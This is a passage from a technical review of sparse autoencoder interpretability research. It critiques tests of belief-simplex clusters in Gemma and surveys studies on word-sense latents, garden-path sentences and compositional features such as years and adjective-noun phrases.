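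The very low p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, make the result look more certain than it is. With 50 tokens, a one-sided test of this kind gives about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ whenever the coordinates do better on every token, however small the margins. The calculation also treats the tokens as independent, although all 50 regressions for a cluster use the same coordinates on the same samples of text.

Most of the positive evidence comes from fairly large clusters. Four of the 13 candidates have six latents or fewer, and only one of those four passed.

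### The grammatical-person cluster

The three corners of cluster 768_596 seem to correspond to grammatical person. A language model compared the texts near each corner and described them as third-person or impersonal, first-person and subjective, and second-person or instructional. The researcher has medium confidence in this interpretation.

Near the corners, the coordinates did better than the best latent on 98% of the tokens, with an average R² of 0.27 against 0.22. In the interior, they did better on only 16%. Their average R² there was −0.003, no better than always guessing the average, compared with 0.093 for the best latent. A cluster that represents uncertainty about grammatical person should be informative in the interior, because the uncertain cases lie there.

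The third corner is also poorly defined. The researcher calls it a phantom vertex because the texts near it look more like a default case than a clear category, and suspects that fitting simplices to natural text often produces such corners.

The latents themselves point to a simpler explanation. At each corner, almost all of the cluster's activation comes from one latent:

| Corner | Main latent's automatic label | Share of activation |
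|---|---|---|
| Third person, impersonal | code and programming concepts | 99% |
| First person, subjective | non-profit organisations and donations | 97% |
| Second person, instructions | conversational expressions | 100% |

None of these labels mentions grammatical person. Code is impersonal and conversation often addresses someone as "you", so the corners might reflect kinds of text that happen to differ in grammatical person. The automatic labels could also be wrong or too narrow. Either way, this is close to a cluster of three latents that each cover one corner, and these figures can be explained without blending.

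### Why a tiled cluster can pass

The researcher argues that the five passes rule out tiling, because in those clusters the coordinates carry information that no single latent has. But three latents that never co-fire, and so never blend, can also pass. Suppose each fires at one corner of a triangle, always with the same strength, and the corners are equally common. If a token's log-probability is −3 at the first corner, −2 at the second and −1 at the third, the coordinates predict it perfectly. The best single latent can only separate one corner from the other two, so its R² is 0.75.

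A cluster like this should pass near the corners and may well fail in the interior, as the grammatical-person cluster does. The four clusters that pass in the interior are better evidence for blends. But even for these, the test compares the two free coordinates of a three-corner simplex with one activation. Two unrelated latents will usually predict the next word better together than either does alone, even if they don't represent a probability distribution over alternatives.

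A regression on all 26 of the cluster's activations together would be a more informative comparison. The simplex would be a good summary of what the cluster contributes if its two coordinates predicted nearly as well as the activations, but it would be leaving out information that the latents carry if the activations did much better. The fairest comparison would also include a nonlinear model of the activations, since AANet's encoder is nonlinear.

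The 22-latent cluster 512_229, one of the two that pass both versions, shows why this matters. At one of its corners, the activation is spread over a dozen latents, and the largest supplies only 31%. Any single latent is a weak baseline there, and the sum of the dozen might do as well as the simplex. At the other two corners, the same latent supplies essentially all of the activation, so a point between them could reflect a medium strength of that latent instead of a mixture of two alternatives.

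The 26-latent cluster also passes both versions, but its corners are hard to interpret. They roughly separate content words, function words, and a mixed group of technical terms and prepositions. The researcher suggests that the cluster may track something real that is hard to name from short samples, or may combine several overlapping distinctions that help with prediction but don't form a single belief.

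The interior test may also be too strict. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that next-token probabilities are linear in the belief but their logarithms are not. Suppose a token has a probability of 90% at one corner and 0.1% at another. Halfway between them, the correct probability is about 45%, but a straight line through the two log-probabilities gives about 3%. A cluster that did hold beliefs could therefore fail the test, so the test is worth repeating with ordinary probabilities.

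A standard SAE with one latent per corner can represent a blend only if those latents co-fire, and grouping latents by decoder direction does not select for co-firing. A simple first check would be to count how often the main latents of each candidate fire on the same token.

### Null clusters and steering

The researcher regards the contrast between five passing candidates and no passing nulls as the central result, but it is weak evidence because there were only three nulls. If candidates and nulls were equally likely to pass, five passes among the 16 clusters would still all be candidates 29% of the time.

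The nulls also differ in size, with 17, 47 and 51 latents, so two of them are much larger than any candidate. The test picks the best single latent in each cluster, and the best of 51 is likely to be harder to beat than the best of six. None of the nulls is a fair match for the clusters of four to six latents.

A table caption in the paper also conflicts with the table on whether a null cluster passed. In the full results, the null clusters have win rates of 0%, 2% and 16% near the corners, and none is marked as significant, so the caption is probably wrong.

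The researcher also tried steering the model by adding the direction towards a corner to the residual stream, then measured whether the generated text changed as expected. They applied the change at one position, for a limited number of tokens, or throughout the text, and reported each cluster's score for the best combination of settings. The grammatical-person cluster scored highest, at 0.419, for steering between its first-person and third-person corners.

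| | Clusters with a score | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 8 | 0.419 | 0.28 |
| Nulls | 3 | 0.358 | 0.26 |

The best null scored higher than seven of the eight candidates. If candidates and nulls steered equally well, the top score among the 11 would still belong to a candidate 73% of the time. Two of the three nulls also beat 12 of the 13 candidates on a measure of how much next-token predictions differ between corners relative to how much they differ within a corner.

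The researcher describes the grammatical-person cluster as the only one in which prediction and steering agree. But none of the other four passing clusters has a steering score, so they could not have shown such agreement. The 26-latent cluster did not qualify for steering because at least one of its corners scored below 0.15 on the document accuracy check. The grammatical-person cluster's third corner scored 0.069 on the same check, although the steering result does not involve that corner.

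The researcher acknowledges most of these weaknesses. They call the findings preliminary and the effects modest, and note that the nulls' steering scores overlap with those of most candidates. They also accept that correlated surface features of the text could explain the results, which come from one layer of one model. They think the main obstacle is the lack of text in which the hidden variable has a known value at each position. A label such as grammatical person is hard to verify from a single token.

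### Beliefs with known answers

Nobody appears to have repeated the Gemma search. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, cite it in passing as an example of using SAEs to find belief geometry. Their own experiments are relevant to the steering result because a single steering score could hide variation between contexts. When they removed individual latents from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts, the effect on the output rarely pointed in one consistent direction.

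Other work has made progress using sequences with known beliefs. Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had not been trained on these processes and had to infer them from the prompt. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not produce the same shift.

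Compared with the Gemma search, this is much stronger evidence that a full-sized language model can represent a belief as a point in a simplex and use it. But the experiments used artificial strings of letters, and the probes learned from labelled examples, so the results do not show that a cluster of SAE latents would span the same subspace. Balcells and colleagues also leave open whether the models use any part of the belief beyond the next-token probabilities it implies.

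Some beliefs don't fit a flat simplex with a few corners. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.2 represented the mean and spread of a normal distribution when given lists of random numbers drawn from it. As the mean varied, the activations followed a curve. Steering in a straight line from the activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700 made the model's predictions much too spread out when they centred on 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value of 100.

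An equal mixture of the two end distributions would also centre on 500 and have a spread of about 224. So in this experiment, the curve between two beliefs holds intermediate values, while the straight line seems to give something closer to a blend. Fitting a simplex to points from such a curve would produce barycentric coordinates, but interpreting them as probabilities would be wrong.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) comes closest to providing the labelled text that the Gemma search lacked. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B write ordinary-looking documents while steering it along one of eight SAE decoder directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one switched to one of its two neighbours about every 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea controlled this process and could therefore calculate the ideal belief about the active direction at every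 token.

A small transformer trained only on the resulting text tracked these beliefs imperfectly. A linear probe recovered them with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. Most of this ability does not depend on having learned the ring. A second transformer, trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents.

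Jerpelea also distinguishes the geometry of a belief from the geometry of the alternatives. To find the geometry of the alternatives, Jerpelea averaged the transformer's activations for each of the eight states, using only text from before the first switch so that earlier states could not affect the result. The averages contained a ring with the states in the correct order, which fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. But the ring accounted for only 38% of the variance between the averages and did not appear in their first two principal components.

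Jerpelea deliberately chose eight latents that have nearly perpendicular directions and do not co-fire on ordinary text. Neither of the usual ways of forming clusters would have grouped them in Gemma, but the new transformer learned to treat them as values of one variable. Training an SAE on that transformer and running the Gemma search on the SAE's latents would test the method directly, because the correct number of corners and belief at every token are known.

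## Words with several senses

Word senses are easier to check than the alternatives in the Gemma search, because dictionaries list them and annotated corpora record which one a writer meant. If one latent for lenders and another for riverbanks both fire on "bank", a researcher can look up the intended sense and ask why the other latent is active.

### A word vector as a sum of senses

The idea that a word's vector blends its senses is older than SAEs. Word2vec and GloVe, two methods that predate transformers, give each word a single fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. "Tie" therefore has the same vector whether it means a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that this vector is approximately a weighted sum:

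v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + …

The sense vectors on the right are the hypothetical vectors that training would produce if someone marked every "tie" in the corpus with its sense and treated tie₁ and tie₂ as different words. For a word with two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times, the weights are f₁/(f₁ + f₂) and f₂/(f₁ + f₂).

The proof assumes that each passage has a topic vector c and that a word w appears in it with probability proportional to exp(c·v(w)). Under this model, a word's vector is the average of the vectors of its neighbouring words over all its occurrences, up to a linear transformation that is the same for every word. This average equals the sum of the averages for each sense, weighted by the fraction of occurrences that have that sense.

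As with an SAE, knowing that the vector is a sum does not identify its parts. Arora and colleagues narrow the choice by decomposing the whole vocabulary at once. Each word may use at most five directions from a shared set of about 2,000, so most directions have to serve many words. For example, the direction closest to "trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat" also supplies the clothing sense of "tie". The other four directions for "tie" relate to sports leagues, goalless matches, electrical wiring and opera singing. The opera direction is a mistake, and the method often makes such mistakes in a word's last one or two directions. An SAE performs much the same decomposition, but on every token in a text instead of once per word.

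They tested the theory in three ways:

- They merged random pairs of words into artificial words with two known senses, retrained the vectors and compared them with the predicted sums. For GloVe, the average cosine was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.
- They built sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The cosine between a real word's vector and the span of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the embedding method. For a random vector and three random directions in the same 300 dimensions, it would be about 0.1.
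- They gave the algorithm a word and 20 candidate senses. When it picked four, 65% of its picks were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, which is similar to the performance of non-native English speakers.

The artificial words are the best evidence for the frequency weights, because we know their senses and how often each occurs. The dictionary test supports only the weaker claim that a word's vector lies near the span of its sense vectors.

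### An average is not a doubt

Suppose "bank" means a lender in 80% of its occurrences and a riverside in the other 20%. Its fixed vector is a sum that weights these senses 0.8 and 0.2 in both "she sued the bank" and "we picnicked on the grassy bank", although a reader would know which sense is meant in each. The weights reflect how often each sense occurs in the corpus. As Svozil (2025) puts it in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, such a sum summarises a word without identifying the sense of any one occurrence.

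Arora and colleagues use a separate calculation for a single occurrence of a word. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a sense is proportional to its corpus weight multiplied by how likely the surrounding text is given that sense. If the text is 16 times as likely given the riverside sense as given the lender sense, the odds of lender to riverside are 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 16, so the riverside sense has a probability of 80%. They then use these probabilities as weights in a new sum of the sense vectors.

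Both sums lie in the span of the same two sense vectors, so the geometry alone is not enough to tell whether a point in a cluster's span is an average over the corpus or a belief about one sentence.

A transformer also begins with one fixed vector per token, and later layers add information from the context. Some of the original blend of senses may survive in the residual stream for several layers. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) tracked how the senses of "left" separate in BERT, an early language model. They learned a single sparse dictionary for all the layers and examined a direction associated with "left". At the input layer, its activation was about the same whether "left" was a verb ("he left America") or something else ("left hand"). By layer 4, the activation alone was enough to identify the verb with an F1 score, which combines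 precision and recall, of 96.5%.

### Three readings of a blend

In an invented example, a latent labeled "lender" and one labeled "riverside" have activations of 2 and 1 on the word "bank". This has at least three possible explanations. The model may not have resolved which sense applies. The writer may intend both, as in a joke about an angler who keeps his savings in the bank. Or both latents may respond to the spelling rather than the meanings in their labels.

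If the model is undecided and the activations are proportional to its probabilities, the barycentric coordinates are 67% and 33%. Adding words before "bank" that favour the riverside sense tenfold should change the odds from 2:1 to 2:10, or 17% and 83%. With the same total activation, the latents would then fire at 0.5 and 2.5. The other explanations predict something different:

| Change to the text | Undecided | Both senses intended | Spelling |
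|---|---|---|---|
| Add river words before "bank" | Lender falls, riverside rises | Riverside may rise, lender stays near 2 | Both stay near 2 and 1 |
| Add money words before "bank" | Riverside falls, lender rises | Lender may rise, riverside stays near 1 | Both stay near 2 and 1 |
| Replace "bank" with "lender" | Riverside falls to about 0 | Riverside falls, since the pun is gone | Both fall to about 0 |
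| Add any words after "bank" | No change | No change | No change |

The words added to the pun must leave the joke's set-up intact. The explanations can also be true together. If the spelling contributes 1 to each latent and the context contributes another 1 to the lender latent, the activations are again 2 and 1, but the context supports only the lender sense, so it would be wrong to read 2:1 as the model's odds.

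The last row of the table follows from the causal mask in left-to-right models. The mask, which *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes, hides later tokens from the attention calculation, so the activation vector on a token depends only on that token and those before it. "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed" therefore give exactly the same latent activations on "bank". The model can use "steep" to settle the sense, but only in its activations on "steep" and later tokens. BERT has no such mask, and *When Only Time Will Tell* (2024) found that BERT's representation of a temporarily ambiguous verb changed once the words that settled the verb's role appeared.

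In any test that uses human sense labels, a label may rely on words that the model had not yet processed, because the annotator reads the whole sentence.

### Testing the most active latent

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built PS-Eval, a benchmark that tests whether SAEs separate word senses. It has 1,112 pairs of contexts that share a target word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each context, the researchers find the latent that is most active on the target word. In an ideal SAE, the two contexts in a pair would have the same top latent when the meanings match and different ones when they do not.

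For a published GPT-2 small SAE, the reported scores imply roughly these counts:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same top latent | 523 (true positives) | 345 (false positives) |
| Different top latents | 33 (false negatives) | 211 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top latent, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top latents. A useful baseline for both scores is an SAE that can't distinguish meanings because the same latent is always on top.

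| SAE | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66% | 94% | 38% | 73% |
| Pythia-70M | 51% | 72% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 74% | 30% | 60% |
| One latent always on top | 50% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

In the Gemma SAE, the top latent changes in 30% of the pairs with different meanings and in 26% of the pairs with the same meaning, so a change is almost no evidence of a different sense. The GPT-2 SAE separates senses better, but its top latent still stays the same in 62% of the pairs with different meanings.

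Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small. Accuracy rose from 60% with about 6,000 latents to 67% with about 49,000, then levelled off. ReLU SAEs had a higher F1 score (76%) than TopK SAEs (62% to 66%), and the researchers conclude that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not guarantee better separation of senses. But the TopK scores are below the useless SAE's 67%, and all of these SAEs were unusually dense. The ReLU version had about 531 active latents per token, compared with about 68 in the Gemma search, so the ranking may not apply to SAEs in normal use.

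PS-Eval's main weakness for studying clusters is that it uses only the top latent. If a latent for the spelling of "bank" always fires at 5, the top latent will be the same in every context, even if the lender and riverside latents below it separate the senses perfectly. But if the top two latents' activations shift slightly, from 1.6 and 1.4 to 1.4 and 1.6, PS-Eval counts this as a complete change. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning and suggest using the whole distribution of activations.

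One comparison used all the latents. For pairs with different meanings, the SAE's activations were further apart in cosine distance than the model's own activation vectors. But sparse activations tend to be far apart for almost any two inputs, so the distance means little without the same measurement on pairs with the same meaning.

### Sense or spelling

The spelling explanation has been the subject of a more direct study. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

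| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both lenders | "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

The study used 407 nouns and verbs whose senses are far apart, and measured the similarity between neuron activations on the target words. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for synonyms. In LLaMA-2-70B, for example, the average cosines were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

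To compare layers, they divide this gap by the full range of overlap:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

A positive R means that the word contributes more than the meaning. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the influence of spelling weakens with depth but does not disappear.

Ait Hou and Hwa then examined SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. They counted a latent as active on a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. They called it sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its average activations for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the latents active on ambiguous words were sense-blind. At layer 8 of GPT-2, about three out of 19 active latents per word were sense-blind. An SAE with four times as many latents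 had similar percentages, so a shortage of latents is probably not the cause.

However, a latent can be sense-blind without responding to spelling. A latent for nouns, for example, would fire equally on both kinds of bank. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is a GPT-2 latent that is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They say it encodes lexical form, but a latent that fires on so many different words cannot identify the spelling of any of them. Their evidence from neurons is better. Without using sense labels, they selected neurons that fire reliably on one word and not on others. Of these, 67% were sense-blind and only 0.1% strongly preferred one sense.

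Some latents may also be sense-blind because the words that settle the sense often come after the target. GPT-2 would then have the same information in both groups of sentences, and its latents should fire equally. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because BERT and ELECTRA can read the later words and R stays above 0.2 in them too. R also had no significant correlation with position. Analyzing the sentences in which the deciding words come before the target separately would show how much of the sense-blindness is due to word order.

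Results on neurons also give a reason to measure units together. Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers to identify the sense of 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences. Accuracy was 89.8% with GPT-2's sense-selective neurons and still 83.6% with the sense-blind ones. Guessing the most common sense may account for part of the sense-blind neurons' accuracy, and in a smaller test they did no better than chance. Even so, many neurons with weak preferences can together identify a sense, and testing one neuron or latent at a time would miss this.

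Sometimes a single latent blends different senses of a word, which comparing the activations of two latents cannot reveal. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a latent in an ordinary SAE that covers "cookies" as both food and web technology. When the SAE was trained with a penalty on latents that other directions can reconstruct, the two senses had separate latents. The paper presents this as a case study, so it does not show how common such blended latents are.

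### Sentences with two readings

The best evidence that an SAE can show uncertainty between readings comes from grammar rather than word senses. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies garden path sentences, which at first suggest the wrong structure. For example, in "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" could be the object of "signed" or the subject of a new clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was popular".

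They looked for latents in Pythia-70M that affected which continuation was more likely, and labelled them by hand. Some detect objects and favour the first structure, while others detect subjects and favour the second. On the ambiguous fragments, both groups were active, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. The two groups must have fired together on some fragments, because on average more than half of the latents in each group fired, which would be impossible if they never overlapped.

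The latents also affect the model's output. When Hanna and Mueller set the subject latents to 2 and the object latents to 0, and made a similar change to latents for the ends of clauses, the model's preference switched to the second structure. Changing the same number of random latents had no such effect. A separate probe, trained to read sentence structure from the activations, also gave both structures a substantial probability.

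This is good evidence that the model represents both structures, but it does not show that the ratio of the activations matches the model's odds. Showing that would require comparing the ratio with the probabilities of the continuations in each sentence. The first two rows of the study's "bank" table also provide the materials for the test. Replacing "signed" with "arrived" rules out the object reading before "the bill" appears, and the model's predictions shifted in the expected direction. If the object latents also switched off, indecision would be a much better explanation than a fixed response to the words "the bill".

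Hanna and Mueller distinguish between representing two readings of a sentence and recognising that the sentence is ambiguous. To understand a pun, a model has to recognise the ambiguity and treat it as intended. Hanna and Mueller leave open whether models recognise ambiguity, and the studies of word senses above do not test this either.

*Priors in Time* (2025) tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. The SAE activations grouped the words according to the misleading structure, with "man" as a noun, while a method that also models earlier context appeared to recover the correct one. The SAE result on "man" is not necessarily an error, because the model has read only "The old man" at that point and the noun is the more likely reading. No method can find the correct structure from the activations on these three words alone, since those activations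 would be identical if the sentence were "The old man slept".

There is little direct evidence on small clusters of sense latents. PS-Eval reduces each word to one latent, Ait Hou and Hwa classify latents separately, and Hanna and Mueller measure groups of latents but study grammar. No published study appears to take two or three latents for the senses of one word and track their relative strengths as the preceding text changes. The experiment would need only an existing SAE and sentences in which the words that indicate the sense come before the ambiguous word. Replacing the ambiguous word with synonyms would measure the contribution of spelling, and comparing the ratio of the activations with the model's probabilities for continuations such as "loan" and "shore" would show whether they change together.

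## Clusters that combine parts

In some clusters, every active latent applies, because each describes a different part of the same thing. For example, a latent for the 1980s and a latent for years ending in 7 together identify 1987, though neither does so alone. By contrast, when latents for two senses of "bank" co-fire, usually only one sense is right.

### Decades and digits

Bhalla and colleagues found the decade and last-digit latents mentioned earlier by plotting the activations of each SAE's top ten latents on 199 years. Giving each year of a century its own latent would take 100 latents, but ten decade latents and ten last-digit latents can label the same years if one of each fires on every year. Adding ten century latents extends the range to 1,000 years with 30 latents in total. The latents in Llama don't fit this scheme exactly. Their activations rise and fall smoothly, and ten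 latents per SAE are too few to show a complete set of decades and digits.

The cheaper code also gives something up, as Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains with coloured shapes. If every pair of colour and shape has its own unit, a later neuron can use a linear function to pick out any set of pairs, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. With separate units for colours and shapes, it cannot. The same is true of years. Suppose a later neuron should respond to 1914 and 1939, when the world wars began, but not to 1919 or 1934. A linear function of the latents gives each year a score for its decade plus a score for its digit:

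| Year | Score |
|---|---|
| 1914 | a(1910s) + b(4) |
| 1939 | a(1930s) + b(9) |
| 1919 | a(1910s) + b(9) |
| 1934 | a(1930s) + b(4) |

The scores for 1914 and 1939 have the same total as the scores for 1919 and 1934, so no threshold can separate the two pairs.

A related problem arises when one activation vector has to describe two objects. The same four latents, for red, blue, circle and square, could fire for a red circle and a blue square or for a blue circle and a red square. *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that a search for meaningful directions can miss the information that binds parts together. Some of that information may be in "ID" vectors, which have no meaning of their own and only mark which parts belong together.

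### From parts to a position

Separate parts can still place a token along a continuous-looking curve. Bhalla and colleagues describe the shape of the years in Llama as a helix, like a coiled spring. Suppose that the helix makes one turn per decade. Let D be the number of full decades since 1900, u the last digit and h the rise per year. The point for each year is then

(cos 36u°, sin 36u°, h(10D + u)) = (cos 36u°, sin 36u°, hu) + (0, 0, 10hD)

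On the right-hand side, the vector containing u depends only on the digit and the vector containing D depends only on the decade. A digit latent and a decade latent can therefore add up to the correct point for every year. The decade vectors all lie on one line, so a single latent whose activation grows with the decade could replace the ten decade latents.

In this case, the individual latents describe the subspace completely. The latent for 7 contributes the same vector to 1937 and 1987, and its activation carries no information about the decade. But the cluster still fails Engels and colleagues' test for separability, because no rotation of the axes splits the helix into independent parts. The height of the curve also rises within each decade, so the digit can be determined from the height alone.

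A better test for this kind of cluster is to compare differences between activation vectors. If decade and digit contribute separately, changing 1914 to 1919 should move the vector by the same amount and in the same direction as changing 1934 to 1939. Repeating this for many years would show how much of the subspace the separate parts leave unexplained, which is what a joint reading could add.

### When the parts depend on each other

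In real text, the decade gives some information about the digit. For example, 2021 appears far more often than 2028 in training text that ends in 2023. This dependence alone does not make the span a better unit, because the two latents still identify 2021 correctly. A joint reading matters when the combination carries information that the separate parts lose.

Uncertainty about the year is one such case. Suppose a model considers 1914 and 1939 equally likely and rules out every other year. If it stores its beliefs about the decade and the final digit separately, it stores 50% for the 1910s, 50% for the 1930s, 50% for a final 4 and 50% for a final 9. But a model that gave 25% each to 1914, 1919, 1934 and 1939 would store the same numbers.

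Shai and colleagues call the separate version a factored representation. For ten decades and ten digits, it takes 9 + 9 = 18 dimensions, while storing a probability for every year takes 99. They prove that the factored version loses no information if the parts remain independent given the observed tokens, and that otherwise it can make predictions worse. They also trained small transformers on data whose hidden processes depended on each other. The transformers learned a factored representation first, then gradually added dimensions to recover the missing information.

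If language models do the same, some information about combinations may lie outside the span of the decade and digit latents. Studying those latents jointly would not recover that information, so a researcher would need to find the extra directions, such as one specific to 1914.

### What a co-firing search would find

The choice of text affects whether the latents in such a cluster co-fire more often than chance. Suppose one token in 1,000 is a year, with all decades and final digits equally common. The latents for the 1980s and for a final 7 each fire on 0.01% of tokens and co-fire on 0.001%, which is 1,000 times the rate expected by chance. Among year tokens alone, each fires on 10% and they co-fire on 1%, as expected by chance. A search for latents that co-fire more often than chance would therefore link these two in ordinary text but not in a list of dates.

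A full set of ten decade latents and ten digit latents could also be mistaken for a diluted one. Decade latents exclude each other, as do digit latents, which gives 90 negative couplings. The 100 pairs of one decade latent and one digit latent have positive couplings in ordinary text. The signed cohesion is (100 − 90)/190, or about 0.05. This low cohesion and the large number of latents would count as dilution under Bhalla and colleagues' definition, although none of the latents is redundant. Some of the extra latents they found for years may therefore belong to an efficient code.

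### Grading between two poles

A cluster can also grade a token between two poles, such as negative and positive sentiment. How strongly the latents fire then determines where the token falls, so a sentiment of 3 is stronger than a sentiment of 1. In an idealised decade-and-digit code, by contrast, the year depends only on which latents fire, so activations of 3 and 1 mean the same year as activations of 1 and 3.

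If the poles point in opposite directions, their latents form an antipodal pair and do not need to co-fire. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives sentiment as an example of an axis that a standard SAE has to split this way, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the split doubles the number of latents each such axis needs.

The AbsTopK encoder avoids the split by keeping the k values with the largest magnitudes, along with their signs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that switching from TopK to AbsTopK reduced reconstruction error by 30% to 40% in synthetic tests but increased it on activations from a language model and a vision model. According to the paper, this conflicts with earlier results, possibly because of differences in training.

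Signed activations would not merge a decade latent with a digit latent, because the two are not opposites. They also would not help much with latents that are only partly opposed. For example, latents for cold and hot weather might both fire weakly on a mild day. Their ratio would then give a position between cold and hot, much as in the tiled features described earlier.

### The union test

If parts simply combine, the latents active on a combination should be the union of the latents active on each part. Bolik and colleagues call this union consistency. They test it by recording which latents fire on each of two features alone and on both together, then comparing the set for the combined input with the union of the other two.

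Suppose latents 3 and 8 fire on "red", and latents 5, 9 and 12 fire on "square". The union has five latents. If latents 3, 5, 8, 9 and 20 fire on "red square", then:

- recall, the share of the union that is still active, is 4/5;
- precision, the share of the active latents that belong to the union, is also 4/5;
- the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of latents in both sets by the number in either, is 4/6.

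Bolik and colleagues first ran the test on synthetic 50-dimensional activations containing 10, 50 or 100 nearly perpendicular features, each present 20% of the time. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and between 8 and 100 latents. All three scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1. The weakest results came from narrow SAEs trained on the ten-feature data, where recall fell but precision stayed near 1. These SAEs failed to activate some expected latents but activated almost no unexpected ones. Bolik and colleagues suggest hedging as a likely cause.

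However, the test inputs contained only one or two features. With 100 features in total, a typical training input contained about 20, and only about one of the 15 million training inputs would have had that few by chance. Bolik and colleagues report similar results when features were present more or less often.

They repeated the test in 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 features. SAEs with far fewer latents than features did badly, but others passed reliably without one latent per feature. In a third version, they took the feature directions from an SAE for Gemma 3 270M. The scores dipped at around 200 latents and recovered in wider SAEs. Some very narrow SAEs also scored well, but Bolik and colleagues treat these results with caution. If the same few latents fire on every input, the union test is easy to pass, and passing it is not evidence of how parts combine.

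### Adding adjectives to a noun

The adjective experiment mentioned at the start applies the same idea to language models. Bolik and colleagues chose 200 nouns by hand, with compatible adjectives for properties such as colour, size or condition. They placed each phrase in the sentence "This is a … ." and added the adjectives one at a time. The lost-latent rate is the share of the bare noun's latents that are no longer active after adjectives are added.

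The range of 20% to 60% given earlier comes from the main test, on Gemma 3 270M. With one adjective, the figure rose with depth and approached 50% in the deeper layers. Using five adjectives instead of one added roughly 20 percentage points. The pattern was broadly similar in larger Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Some of these losses should happen even if the parts combine perfectly. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes directly after "a", but in "This is a yellow shovel" it does not, so a latent for nouns that directly follow an article would correctly switch off. Bolik and colleagues also compared each phrase with the one before it and usually found the largest loss at the first adjective, which fits this explanation. Later adjectives caused smaller but still substantial losses, so the change in grammar is unlikely to explain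 all of the losses.

TopK SAEs cannot pass the union test unless the parts share enough latents. For example, if k is 64 and the noun and adjective each activate 64 latents with no overlap, the union has 128 latents, but only 64 can be active on the combination. Recall and Jaccard similarity are then at most 0.5. The GPT-2 SAEs in the study are TopK SAEs, so part of their shortfall on the test comes from this limit on active latents.

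The rate can also overstate the change because the test ignores activation strengths. Suppose ten latents fire on "shovel", two at 20 and eight at 1. If the eight weak latents switch off, the lost-latent rate is 80%, but the two that remain supplied 40 of the original total activation of 48. A more informative test would project the noun's activation vector onto the span of its original latents, with and without the adjective. If the projection hardly changed, the span would be more stable than the list of active latents.

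### What happens to the missing latents

Bolik and colleagues checked whether latents missing at one layer had been active earlier by running that layer's SAE on the activations of all earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the missing latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in early and late layers. In Llama it was about 40% throughout. An SAE may be inaccurate on layers it was not trained on, but the result suggests that many of these latents correspond to something the model computed earlier and then no longer represented.

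They also looked at pre-activations, the values the encoder computes before setting some of them to zero. A pre-activation near zero means that little of the latent's content is present, while a strongly negative one suggests that something is suppressing the latent. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the missing latents that had been active earlier had pre-activations near zero on the noun, and few had negative ones, so most seem to have faded rather than been suppressed.

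Mistral and GPT-2 did not fit this pattern, probably partly because their SAEs work differently. In Mistral, almost all of these latents counted as negative. The Mistral SAEs use ReLU, so an inactive latent always has a pre-activation of zero or less, and Bolik and colleagues counted anything below −0.1 as negative. In GPT-2, neither category accounted for many of the latents. A TopK SAE can switch off a latent with a clearly positive pre-activation because k other latents have higher values.

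To measure how interpretable the latents were, Bolik and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe each one and then use the description to predict where it fires. Latents that disappeared tended to score a little lower than those that survived, but the ranges overlapped heavily.

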